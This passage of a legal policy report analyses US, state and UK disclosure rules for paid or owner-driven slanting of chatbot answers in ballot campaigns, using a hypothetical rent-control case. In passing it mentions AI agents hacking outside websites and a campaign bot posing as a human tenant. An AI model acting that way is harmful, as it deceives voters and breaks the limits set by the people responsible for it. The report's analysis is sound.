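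| Paid steering | Arguably | Probably | No | No |
| Source seeding | Yes, on the original post | Yes, if a site sold the placement | No | No |
| Owner steering | No | No | Only for pages with express advocacy | No |
| Campaign chatbot | No, on the committee's own site | Only if a contractor sells the service | No | Only if it poses as a person |

### Paid posts in California and Texas

California's rule, set out in Public.Law's *Government Code section 84513*, applies when a committee pays someone to post online content supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot measure. The post must include a notice, such as "The author was paid by" followed by the committee's name and registration number. Under California law, a group becomes a committee if it spends $1,000 or more in a year independently urging voters to pass or reject a ballot measure, so the landlords would normally qualify.

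The paid-post rule depends on the purpose of the payment and can cover posts that don't tell anyone how to vote, so it suits paid steering better than the federal rules do. *Advertisements by a Paid Third-Party Influencer* (2024), a regulation from the California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance watchdog, limits the rule to content that looks like the speaker's own opinion and appears on a page the committee doesn't own. An AI answer that the landlords have paid to slant meets both conditions.

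The operator's best defence is that a chatbot's answer isn't a "post". The chatbot writes each answer for one person, most answers never become public, and the regulation's examples are social media accounts and blogs. If the landlords spend all their money on a slant that never urges a "no" vote, they can argue that they aren't a committee at all.

The rule works better for source seeding. If a California committee bought the Reddit posts that Visigent offered in Massachusetts, each post would need the notice. Reddit posts are short, so retrieval software would probably pass the notice to the chatbot with the rest of the text, but the chatbot could still leave it out of its answer. The rule exempts posts on the committee's own website and most posts by its employees on their own accounts.

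Until this year, California couldn't fine anyone who broke the rule. The Commission could only ask a court to order compliance, which could take months, according to *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026). This became an obvious problem in the 2026 primary for governor, when the billionaire Tom Steyer's campaign paid dozens of influencers. One of them, Shaka Smith, opened his video with "This is an ad", but the Commission is investigating others who allegedly disclosed nothing.

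Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1130, a bill to fix this, on 19 September. The fine is $5,000 a post, and a violation can also be a misdemeanour (Stan, 2026, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*). California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so the fines probably came too late for the midterms.

Nakano (2026) explains in *Legislative Update* that the poster and the committee will share liability for penalties. If the rule covers paid steering of chatbot answers, a chatbot company would therefore have its own reason to insist on a notice. Committees must also label these payments in their campaign reports as payments for third-party posts, a more informative description than "digital consulting". The Commission expects to need one more enforcement employee.

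Texas reached a similar result by narrowing an exemption. Ordinary people who post political advertising online don't need a disclosure statement, but the Texas Ethics Commission's *Adopted Rules* (2024) removed that exemption from August 2024 for anyone who posts "in return for consideration". In 2023, an agency had paid influencers to defend the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, after his impeachment, without clear disclosure. The Texas Tribune reported that opponents called the commission "secret speech police", while its lawyer said it was only cutting back an exception.

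The Texas rule would do little about the landlords' slanted answer. The state's definition of political advertising includes messages on websites, but the state requires the disclosure statement only for express advocacy, which an instruction to lead with housing supply would rarely produce.

### Washington's public records

Washington State's Fair Campaign Practices Act regulates sellers of advertising, which it calls "commercial advertisers". Since 2018 the term has included anyone who "sells the service of communicating messages" through paid digital channels, according to the statutory text quoted in Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026). A chatbot company that sold slanted answers would fit that description well.

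The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) lists what sellers of political ads must record: the buyer's name, the cost, the manner of payment and "the exact nature and extent of the services rendered". Digital platforms must also keep a copy of the ad and describe the audience they targeted and reached. They must update the records within 24 hours, keep them for five years and send them within two business days to anyone who asks.

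For paid steering, the "nature and extent" of the service is the instruction to lead with housing supply. The operator could argue that the Act covers mass communication and that a chatbot answers people one at a time. But the same instruction would shape the answer for everyone in the city who asked about rent control. Washington's definition of political advertising also includes indirect appeals for votes.

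The Act also avoids a weakness of the EU's complaint procedure, which requires people to identify an ad before they can complain about it. In Washington, one person asked Meta for every political ad it had shown in the state since 2016. A reporter could send a chatbot company the same request without having noticed a slanted answer. But the renter wouldn't see any notice and would depend on the reporter to ask before the vote.

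Meta paid a $200,000 penalty in 2018 for incomplete responses to two requests for ad records. It then stopped accepting political ads in Washington State, but some still ran. Three people later made 12 more requests, and Meta didn't dispute that its responses broke the law. Its public Ad Library already had much of the information, but it gave only ranges for prices and audiences and left out sponsors' street addresses.

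The trial court fined Meta $10,000 for each of 822 violations, counting each of 411 ads twice because more than one request covered them. It tripled the total to $24.66 million because Meta had broken the law intentionally. With legal costs, the judgment came to about $35 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* describes the penalty as probably the largest ever for campaign finance violations in the United States.

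In June 2026 the state's highest court upheld Meta's liability by six votes to three, but no single line of reasoning had a majority. Six justices accepted the trial court's way of counting violations, while the other three would have counted each ad once, which would have halved the penalty. But three of the six who accepted the trial court's count voted to reverse the penalty as unconstitutionally excessive. With no majority for or against it, the penalty stood.

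It is unclear how the penalty would be calculated for a chatbot. The basic penalty would be at most $10,000 if the landlords' instruction counted as one ad, but it could be $50 million if 5,000 slanted answers counted separately.

Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), dated 13 November, asks the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. A state judge has meanwhile paused the order requiring Meta's full compliance, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

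### Owners who alter search results

Section 84512 of California's Government Code covers one form of owner steering. It requires a business to report to the Secretary of State if it alters the search results it generates to emphasise or bury material containing express advocacy. The business must name the candidate or measure, the side it took, the dates and the people who made the decision. The state then publishes the report.

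Suppose the chatbot company's owner dislikes rent control and has "Vote no" pages moved up the list that the chatbot searches. If those pages count as "online search results", the company must file a report, but not until 31 January, almost three months after a November vote. The company probably wouldn't have to report telling the model to stress housing supply, because that changes the chatbot's own wording and doesn't promote any page containing express advocacy.

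The rule exempts a business that delivers a paid ad for someone else. It therefore leaves paid steering to the other laws.

### The bot law

In 2018 California made it illegal to use a bot deceptively to influence a vote, but the offence is narrow. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, the person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the law.

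Paid steering in ChatGPT wouldn't break this law, because its users already know that they are talking to an AI. A "Rent Facts" assistant with "I'm an AI" at the top wouldn't break it either, even if it argued the landlords' case without naming them.

California's bot law would cover a landlords' campaign chatbot that posed on social media as a tenant who had changed her mind about rent control. The state would still have to prove the landlords' intent, which may often be hard, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). If the chatbot sent text messages instead, the landlords could argue that the law didn't apply, because it covers only public-facing websites and applications (Legalfina, *Section § 17940*).

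A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have put a broader duty on anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously, according to AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). LegiScan's *CA AB410* shows it stalled in a committee that August. A notice that Dana is a bot would be useful to the renter, but it wouldn't reveal who was paying for Dana.

### Notices on AI-generated campaign ads

WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists 23 states with laws on AI-generated or deceptive media. Most of the election laws require a notice, and many apply only in the 60 to 120 days before an election. They mainly target *deepfakes* of candidates, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of them doing or saying something that never happened.

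The landlords' measure has no candidate who could be deepfaked, and the chatbot's answer is text. California's AB 2355 requires committees to label ads that are "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". That label, like the one in the 2024 federal bill, would add nothing to an AI answer, but it would be useful on an ad beside the answer that showed a fake photograph of a derelict building.

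Court rulings on the stricter deepfake laws show some limits on what states can require. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked California's AB 2839, which banned knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated election content, and struck it down in August 2025. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the frame of the parody video at issue. A one-line sponsor notice under a 200-word answer would not have that problem.

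The judge also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to police users' deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post. Section 230 should protect a chatbot company less, because its own model writes the answer. Washington State's Court of Appeals also rejected a Section 230 defence from Meta.

### Why courts treat payers and publishers differently

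The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel disclosure as well as its power to silence people. Courts usually judge election disclosure laws under *exacting scrutiny*. The law must be substantially related to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. *Strict scrutiny*, which applies to many laws that single out speech by its subject, requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means, and few laws survive it.

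Laws requiring disclaimers that name the payer usually pass the easier test. In *Citizens United*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a disclaimer prevents nobody from speaking and lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. Although her case differs from that of an association paying $50,000 to have someone else make its argument, a state law requiring a name on every political message would conflict with the ruling.

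In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down a Maryland law that required online platforms, including newspapers, to publish who had bought political ads and at what price. The court's main concern was that the law gave platforms a reason to stop selling these ads. A candidate or a landlords' association will normally accept a disclaimer and keep advertising because it wants to win the vote, but a newspaper sells ads for revenue and will stop if keeping the records costs more than the ads bring in. The public then hears less political speech even though none has been banned. The court found that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, but limited its ruling to news outlets.

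Meta made the same argument in Washington, with some evidence, since Google and Yahoo also stopped selling political ads there. Trade groups supporting Meta argued that the state's law "promotes only silence", according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Meta In Battle Over Political Ads*. Small campaigns may lose the most, because online ads are cheaper than television ads.

The lead opinion in Washington replied that Meta's withdrawal was a business decision and that the law didn't stop it from carrying the ads. It also relied on *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for broadcasters. Only Meta knew whom each ad had reached, so campaign reports couldn't replace its records. The opinion rejected a simple "political" label because it would give voters almost no information about who was behind an ad.

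Three other justices upheld the law on different grounds, treating Meta's dealings with its advertisers as commercial speech, which gets less protection. The three dissenters wanted a trial on how heavy the law's burden was. Because the six justices who upheld the law split evenly on the reasons, the Washington case settles less than a 6–3 ruling normally would. It also conflicts with *McManus* on whether a seller's decision to stop selling political ads counts against the law.

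Meta also argues more broadly that preventing corruption is the only interest strong enough to justify burdens on political speech. That rule would leave little justification for disclosure requirements in ballot measure campaigns, which have no candidate to corrupt. It is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bellotti* and the Berkeley rent-control case, which both treated disclosure as an acceptable way to inform voters about ballot measures.

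### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

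In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this was still true if the platform left those decisions to an AI.

A deliberately slanted answer has a stronger claim to protection as speech than an ordinary one, because a person chose the slant. The state could still require disclosure, since newspaper ads are also protected speech and carry disclaimers. It could also regulate the sale of influence instead of the answer. If the three Washington justices are right about commercial speech, a duty to disclose that the landlords bought influence would face an easier test even if the answer had full protection.

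### Should the chatbot's operator have to disclose?

State legislators introduced many chatbot bills in 2026, but few dealt with advertising. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* identifies six themes in the bills, including age checks, safety and data protection, but not advertising. Some bills would restrict advertising indirectly by banning the use of people's chat data for ads, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Such a ban would make it harder for the landlords to target a worried renter, but they could still pay to slant the answers everyone gets.

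Enacted laws follow the same pattern. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a Washington law, in force from January 2027, that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The clearest proposal to make operators disclose paid influence is the federal AI Advertising Disclosure Act, which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in August.

The best argument for such a duty is that only the operator can give the renter the information when she needs it. The landlords can file a report, but they don't control what appears on her screen and don't know who asked about rent control. The operator wrote the instruction, has the contract and can add a disclosure below each affected answer. It also resembles Steyer's influencers more than a newspaper that prints a finished ad, because it makes the argument in its own voice.

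The case against such a law starts with Washington, where sellers left the market. If chatbot companies did the same, the landlords could move their money to source seeding, and the operator would have nothing to disclose. Small campaigns might also lose a cheap way to reach voters. Each state could define "political" differently, and a company facing a $10,000 penalty per answer might make its chatbot refuse to discuss ballot measures. Renters, whom the law is meant to help, would then lose a useful source of information.

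That last danger is serious if the law covers political answers in general, but much smaller if the duty applies only when the operator has knowingly accepted money to influence answers on an election or ballot measure. Such an operator doesn't have to classify millions of conversations, because the contract identifies the subject. If it stops selling influence over its answers, the public loses little, since the landlords can still buy a labelled ad wherever one is on sale.

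A narrow duty of this type would probably survive exacting scrutiny, and it addresses much of the concern in *McManus*. It would not cover an owner who slants answers without being paid. A state that tried to cover owners too would be regulating a company's own opinions, with no sale to justify doing so, and its law would be much harder to defend in court.

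## US native advertising rules and the AI Advertising Disclosure Act

American consumer law already comes close to requiring an AI operator to disclose that someone has paid to influence its answers, if the payer is selling something. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising and other business practices, has dealt for decades with ads that look like something else. A bill introduced in Congress in August 2026 would write a version of the FTC's approach into law for chatbots. The bill's wording is broad enough to cover politics, although its drafters seem to have had shopping in mind.

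### A paid recommendation under existing rules

Suppose a moving company pays a chatbot's operator to recommend it whenever a renter asks how to move cheaply. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a comment to the agency, Free Press (2026), a media reform group, explains that the FTC must show a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably under the circumstances. It doesn't have to find a customer who was actually misled. *Material* means likely to affect people's choices. The renter assumes nobody paid for the recommendation, and would probably trust it less if she knew the company had.

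The FTC applied this test to native advertising in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015). Even if every statement in an ad is true, the ad can be deceptive if its format leads people to think the message is independent or impartial. A label can prevent the deception if people notice and understand it, though experimental results vary on how often they do.

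FTC staff had already applied similar reasoning to search engines. In 2002, after a complaint from the consumer group Commercial Alert, they asked search companies to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones. They wrote again in 2013, to 24 search engines, because the labels had become harder to notice. People expect a search engine to rank its ordinary results by relevance, so a paid result among them is misleading. A chatbot that picks one moving company out of hundreds is also ranking them, and the renter never sees the list. In the 2013 letters, which covered voice assistants, FTC staff made clear that the principle would still apply if search took other forms.

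The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, treat the chatbot more like an influencer. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that people are likely to believe reflects the opinions or findings of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must disclose any *material connection* with the advertiser, such as payment or free products, that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight it gives the endorsement. The 2023 version also covers endorsers that only appear to be a person or an institution, such as computer-generated influencers, so an operator's argument that its chatbot isn't a person would probably fail.

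The department store Lord & Taylor broke both sets of principles in one campaign. It gave 50 fashion influencers the same dress and paid them $1,000 to $4,000 each to post photos of themselves in it. It also paid a fashion magazine for an article about the collection. Neither the posts nor the article disclosed the payments, and the company settled with the FTC in 2016.

The moving company's deal resembles both the paid article and the paid influencer, because the chatbot writes the text and also appears to vouch for the company. The FTC could pursue both the advertiser and the operator. But its policy statements and guides don't have the force of rules, so it would have to prove deception under Section 5 in each case. A first offence normally leads to an order to stop, without a fine.

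### Why a paid political answer is different

The landlords' association wants the chatbot to talk about housing supply, not to sell a product. The FTC has authority over the association itself, because the Supreme Court held in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) that the agency can regulate a non-profit association that brings substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. But the FTC can act against misleading messages only if they are commercial, and a paid argument about a ballot measure normally isn't.

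The FTC can regulate a trade association's sales pitch even when it is phrased as a contribution to public debate. In the 1970s an egg industry group ran ads claiming that no scientific evidence linked eggs to heart disease. It defended them as one side of a scientific controversy, but in 1977 a federal appeals court let the FTC treat them as advertising because they were meant to sell eggs.

The landlords also have a financial motive, but that isn't enough to make their speech commercial. An answer telling renters that flats without rent control are better maintained, followed by the names of the association's members, might resemble the egg ads. The Endorsement Guides define a "product" broadly enough to include an entire industry, so paid praise for landlords as a group could arguably count as endorsing a product, but paid criticism of a law that landlords dislike is further from a sale.

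The same division applies to influencers. An influencer paid by a mattress company must disclose the payment under the FTC's principles, but one paid by a Senate campaign is covered by election law, and the FEC exempts her from disclosing it. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act would amend election law without involving the FTC. Semafor reported that it would require labels on some posts that political committees pay influencers to make. Its text refers to "audiovisual or audio-only content", so a chatbot's written answer would fall outside the bill even if a committee had paid to slant the answer.

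### What the operator claims about its chatbot

The FTC could still act against a paid political slant by challenging what the operator tells its customers rather than the rent-control argument itself. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If it sold the landlords a slant, that promise would be false, and a false claim about a commercial service is an ordinary Section 5 case whatever the answer is about.

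The FTC would also have to show that the promise matters to customers. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the NAI, a trade body for advertising companies, recalls that OpenAI's biggest competitors ran Super Bowl commercials presenting ads as a threat to chatbots' integrity. Super Bowl commercials are expensive, so those competitors probably thought customers cared about the issue.

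The FTC would have a harder time pursuing an operator that has promised nothing, because it would have to argue that offering a general-purpose assistant implies that its answers aren't for sale.

In July 2026 the agency announced a draft policy statement, based on a similar theory of implied promises, warning that an AI company may be deceiving its customers if it skews its system's answers for ideological reasons without telling them (FTC, 2026). In the draft, as quoted by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2026), the agency reasons that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" when people ask an AI for something.

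This theory doesn't require a payment or an advertisement, so it could reach owner steering, which almost no disclosure law covers. An owner who instructed a chatbot to argue against rent control would be pursuing an undisclosed ideological objective. The landlords' paid slant should be covered too, because the renter is misled in the same way whether the operator acted out of conviction or for $50,000.

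The remedy would tell her less than an ordinary disclaimer would. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, as long as it makes clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those its customers requested or would expect. An operator might meet that standard with a prominent notice that its assistant favours market-based housing policy, even if the notice didn't mention the landlords.

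The draft came out of a dispute over state laws that require changes to AI outputs. An executive order of December 2025 directed the FTC to address these laws, and in its announcement the agency criticises Colorado's AI law by name. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* points out that a proposed policy statement isn't a rule and doesn't create legal obligations by itself.

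The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, wants the FTC to abandon the proposal. It objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the agency treats attempts to remove discrimination from AI systems as ideological bias. The same objection applies to rent control. To enforce the policy, the FTC would have to decide what counts as an unslanted answer, and its political leadership could find "ideology" in an ordinary answer it disliked. A duty that depends on payment avoids this problem because an investigator only has to establish that a payment was made.

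### Chatbot ads and the FTC so far

The FTC's most direct comment on paid material in AI answers is *The Luring Test*, a staff blog post from May 2023. It advised that generative AI output should clearly separate paid from unpaid material, and that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering them towards a product. Staff posts carry little legal weight, and some of the 2023 guidance has been deleted, including a post cited in Markey's letter. That post warned that companies could exploit users' emotional attachment to a chatbot, for example by making a promotion look like a friend's recommendation.

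In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they run companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' attention. Its later actions have mostly concerned other dangers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported in September that the agency had confirmed an investigation, amid cases of AI agents hacking outside websites. In October the agency subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

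State officials have shown more interest in the ads. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York subpoenaed OpenAI in June for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors.

As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over paid content inside a chatbot's answer, so no court has tested whether the rules for native ads and endorsements apply to a chatbot. The lack of cases isn't surprising, since Qiu and Mei found no major service that openly sells such content.

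### What would trigger a notice under the Magaziner bill

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, drafted a statute that would settle the question. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), in the text dated 11 August, would require operators to disclose paid influence on an answer in any of four situations:

1. The answer mentions or recommends a product, service or entity "pursuant to a commercial arrangement", even if the user didn't ask for a recommendation.
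2. The answer is general and a commercial arrangement influenced it, for example by adding, ranking or leaving out a brand in the middle of ordinary advice.
3. The chatbot produced the answer using a system prompt, a retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under a commercial arrangement.
4. The answer contains an affiliate link or a referral code, which earns somebody a commission.

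The landlords' slanted answer wouldn't meet the test for named products, because it can explain how rent control affects housing supply without naming a product, service or organisation. But if the chatbot quoted the association as an authority, that could count as mentioning an "entity".

The test for general answers fits much better. The renter asked for information, the answer is general, and the landlords' money influenced it. The bill's term *commercial arrangement* covers any exchange of money, data, special access or anything else of value that affects what an AI answer contains. The payer doesn't need a commercial purpose, so a payment to sway a referendum would qualify.

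An operator could reply that the bill's title refers to advertising and that its examples of influence on general answers all involve brands. The announcement from Rep. Magaziner's office, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), supports that reading, since its examples are a drug, a loan, and shopping and travel recommendations. But the bill introduces its own examples with "including", which normally means that the list isn't complete, so the landlords have the weaker argument.

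They would have even more trouble with the test for funded inputs. If their $50,000 paid for the instruction to lead with supply, a third party funded the system prompt, and the subject of the answer doesn't matter. This test would not cover an operator that adjusted word probabilities instead, because the bill lists only prompts, retrieval sources and fine-tuning data, but the test for general answers still would.

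### The problem of source seeding

When the landlords instead pay a web-content firm whose article influences the chatbot's answer, the operator receives nothing. The deal may still meet the definition of a commercial arrangement, which doesn't require the operator to be a party. The article is also a retrieval source that a third party funded. Read literally, the bill would require the operator to disclose a deal it may know nothing about.

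Another definition in the bill supports the literal reading. It defines *sponsored content* as an AI-generated response that promotes a specific product, service or entity because of an arrangement "between the covered entity and a third party", which means a deal with the operator. This definition applies only to a separate ban on presenting sponsored content as the chatbot's own reasoning. When drafters include a limit in one definition and leave it out of another, courts usually assume that the omission was intentional.

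| Route | Must the operator disclose? | Does the ban on posing as the chatbot's own reasoning apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ad | Probably not, if it doesn't affect the answer | No |
| Paid steering | Yes | Only if the answer promotes a named product, service or entity |
| Source seeding | Yes on a literal reading, no if the FTC requires a deal with the operator | No |
| Owner steering | No | No |
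| Campaign chatbot | Only if a contractor runs it for the association and it has more than 50,000 monthly users | Only if it also promotes a named product, service or entity |

However, the literal reading would cover far too much. Reporters work for salaries, so almost every news article a chatbot retrieves exists because of an exchange of money that influences the answer. Operators also license articles from newspapers, which makes those articles retrieval sources that a third party provides under a commercial arrangement. Developers routinely buy fine-tuning data from contractors. If that purchase is enough to require a notice, nearly every answer from a major chatbot would need one, and the notice on the landlords' answer would not distinguish it from the others.

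The bill gives the FTC 180 days after enactment to write any necessary regulations, so the agency could narrow the disclosure requirement. The simplest way would be to cover only content provided under a deal with the tool's operator, which matches the bill's stated purpose of making a tool disclose "when the covered tool provides sponsored content". But this would exempt all source seeding, including through websites that openly name their sponsor.

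A better limit would depend on what the operator knows or can easily detect. Retrieval software could look for notices like those on Clock Tower X's websites, or for the sponsored labels on some of the paid listings that Pouryousef and colleagues found. The operator would have to pass on a sponsor's notice that was on the page when the chatbot read it, but wouldn't be liable for a secret payment between third parties. The landlords could still avoid the duty by publishing unlabelled articles, which no federal rule forbids in a ballot campaign.

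### The notice, the registry and the right to ask

The notice must be in plain language, be visible without scrolling, and appear with or before the affected content. In a long answer, it would have to go near the top. A voice assistant couldn't read it at a lower volume. The notice must also remain if the user saves, exports or shares the conversation, so a renter who forwards the answer to her neighbours would forward the notice too.

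The bill requires the notice to identify "the specific nature of the relationship", such as a paid promotion or an affiliate partnership, but not to name the payer. When a chatbot recommends a moving company, that is usually enough, because the recommendation shows who probably paid. But a renter who sees "paid promotion" above an explanation of rent control couldn't tell whether landlords, a tenants' union, a property developer or a political party paid for it. The FTC might fix this in its regulations, but adding "and the name of the payer" to the bill would be more reliable.

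Operators must also keep a real-time registry of every third-party arrangement that influences AI-generated content. The registry is internal, so reporters couldn't demand to see it the way they can demand an ad seller's records in Washington State. The bill doesn't specify what the entries must contain or how long operators must keep them.

A registry would still give investigators evidence that they couldn't get by testing the chatbot. Camargo proves that two systems with different internals can produce the same distribution of answers. In the earlier example, a payment raised the probability of the word "supply" to about 64%. Another model might produce "supply" 64% of the time because of its training, without anyone having paid. A researcher can't tell these systems apart by asking them questions, but could do so from a registry entry recording the landlords' $50,000 payment.

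The bill also gives users a way to ask, during a conversation, whether a commercial arrangement affected any response they received. A renter could ask at the end without suspecting a particular answer. The provision's heading refers to a requirement to confirm, but its text only requires operators to provide "the ability to ask" and doesn't explicitly require a true answer.

A separate clause bans instructing an AI to deny a commercial relationship when someone asks directly, but it doesn't cover mistaken denials. If the operator changed the model's word probabilities, or fine-tuned it months earlier, the model may have no information about the landlords and could answer "no" without being instructed to. For this protection to be useful, the operator would have to draw the reply from its registry instead of leaving it to the model.

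### Who could sue, and for how much

A breach of the Act would count as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties for a first offence, which it can't do in ordinary Section 5 cases. The maximum is currently more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, unless a federal case against the same company over the same violation was already under way. States could keep or pass stronger laws.

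The bill would also allow private lawsuits. An injured person could ask a court to stop the practice and could recover the greater of her actual financial loss and up to $1,000 per violation. The court could triple the award if the operator acted knowingly or wilfully, and the operator would have to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. If 5,000 renters each received one undisclosed slanted answer under a $50,000 deal, the operator could owe up to $5 million, or $15 million for a knowing violation, so few companies would take that risk for one referendum.

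But renters may struggle to show that they are "injured". A renter who bought an overpriced flight on a chatbot's advice can show that she lost money, but one who voted against rent control after reading a slanted answer can't easily show that the answer changed her vote, or that one vote cost her anything. Federal courts require a concrete harm even when a statute sets a fixed sum in damages. State courts may be more flexible, but the FTC and the attorneys general would probably handle most of the enforcement in political cases.

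The large awards would be harder to defend if the FTC adopted the literal reading of source seeding. The disclosure duty applies whether or not the operator knew about the arrangement, and an operator facing damages for other people's secret deals might stop showing material from small websites.

The bill applies only to operators whose chatbot or AI search tool has more than 50,000 monthly active users. That threshold exempts small businesses with customer service bots, and it makes sense for shopping, where advertisers usually want a large market. But a local referendum campaign needs to reach only one city. In a city the size of Berkeley in 1977, a "Rent Facts" assistant would have had to attract about 70% of registered voters in a month to cross the threshold. The bill also wouldn't apply if landlords paid to slant the AI assistant on a local news site with 30,000 users.

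### The bill's prospects

According to PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), the bill (H.R. 10146) was introduced in late August and then went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates have endorsed it.

Companies and trade groups don't seem to have published objections, probably because they don't expect the bill to pass. If it did advance, they would likely first attack the breadth of "commercial arrangement" and the private lawsuits, then raise the First Amendment arguments that Meta has used against Washington's law. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then, so Magaziner or another member will probably have to reintroduce it.

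## British imprints and Brazil's election rules for AI providers

Laws that apply only when someone pays don't cover an owner who slants a chatbot's answers for free, and many also don't cover campaigners who publish articles on their own websites. British law covers some of those articles based on who published them. Brazil instead regulates what the AI tells the user, and since March 2026 its rules have barred AI providers from recommending or ranking election candidates, even if nobody paid and the user asked.

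### Who needs an imprint in Britain

*Imprint* is the British word for a disclaimer. According to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum to the draft statutory guidance on digital imprints*, Part 6 of the Elections Act 2022 requires promoters of certain digital campaign material to state who they are and on whose behalf they are acting. Delebarre, in *Introducing the new digital campaigning imprints regime*, explains that the rules took effect on 1 November 2023 and apply to promoters anywhere in the world.

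Anyone who pays to publish political material as an online ad needs an imprint, at any time of year. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, gives the example of a paid ad that people would reasonably regard as an attempt to win support for a councillor. By the same reasoning, the landlords would probably need an imprint on an ad reading "Her rent plan would mean fewer homes", which American federal law lets them run online without giving a name. Paid ads campaigning for a particular referendum result also need an imprint.

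Whether unpaid material needs an imprint depends on who it comes from and what it is about. The UK government lists candidates, future candidates, parties, elected representatives and recognised third-party campaigners, which are groups that register to campaign without standing for election themselves. They need an imprint on unpaid material only if it is about an election, a referendum or a recall petition, the procedure by which voters can remove an MP.

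A party that opposes rent control must therefore put its name on a campaign article on its own website, but an association that publishes the same article on its own website has to do so only if it has registered as a campaigner.

The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) explains the rules and how the Commission and the police will enforce them. In *Digital Imprints*, a presentation of the guidance, Nicholson (2023) notes that both bodies must take it into account and that anyone who complies with it has a statutory defence. The guidance therefore has more legal force than the European Commission's non-binding guidelines.

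The biggest recent change is in Scotland. Under a 2025 Act, unregistered campaign groups also need imprints on unpaid digital material, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). But the draft guidance in the Scottish Parliament's *Digital Imprints* (2025) covers only Scottish Parliament and council elections, so it wouldn't apply to a referendum on rent control. Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* describes government plans to extend the duty to unregistered campaigners more widely and to raise the Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. The Electoral Reform Society also wants a public ad library and suggests Latvia as one model. Platforms there must submit contract information, publish their prices and keep a record of every advert.

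### When a chatbot paraphrases a campaign page

An imprint is supposed to stay with the material as it spreads. Who Targets Me's *Digital 'Imprints' are coming to the UK* warned before the rules took effect that candidates who reshared a post or a screenshot might not realise that their version needed the imprint too. Under the Act, someone who shares material that already has a valid imprint doesn't need to add another unless they have materially altered it.

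A chatbot that paraphrases a party's page replaces its wording with new text, which would need a new imprint if the party published it. The chatbot's operator doesn't need one, because it isn't on the list of speakers and nobody has paid it to run an advertisement. The answer can therefore omit the imprint without anyone breaking the law.

The renter loses little without the imprint if the chatbot links to a party's own website, because she can learn nearly as much from the address. She loses more if the source is a campaign group with a "seductive name", because only the imprint shows who is behind it.

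Paid steering of a chatbot's answers is more likely to be covered, because the definition of electronic material includes any text made available to the public or a section of it. An operator could object, as it could under Washington's law, that it answers people one at a time, or that a paid instruction isn't an advertisement. If both objections fail, the answer must name the landlords.

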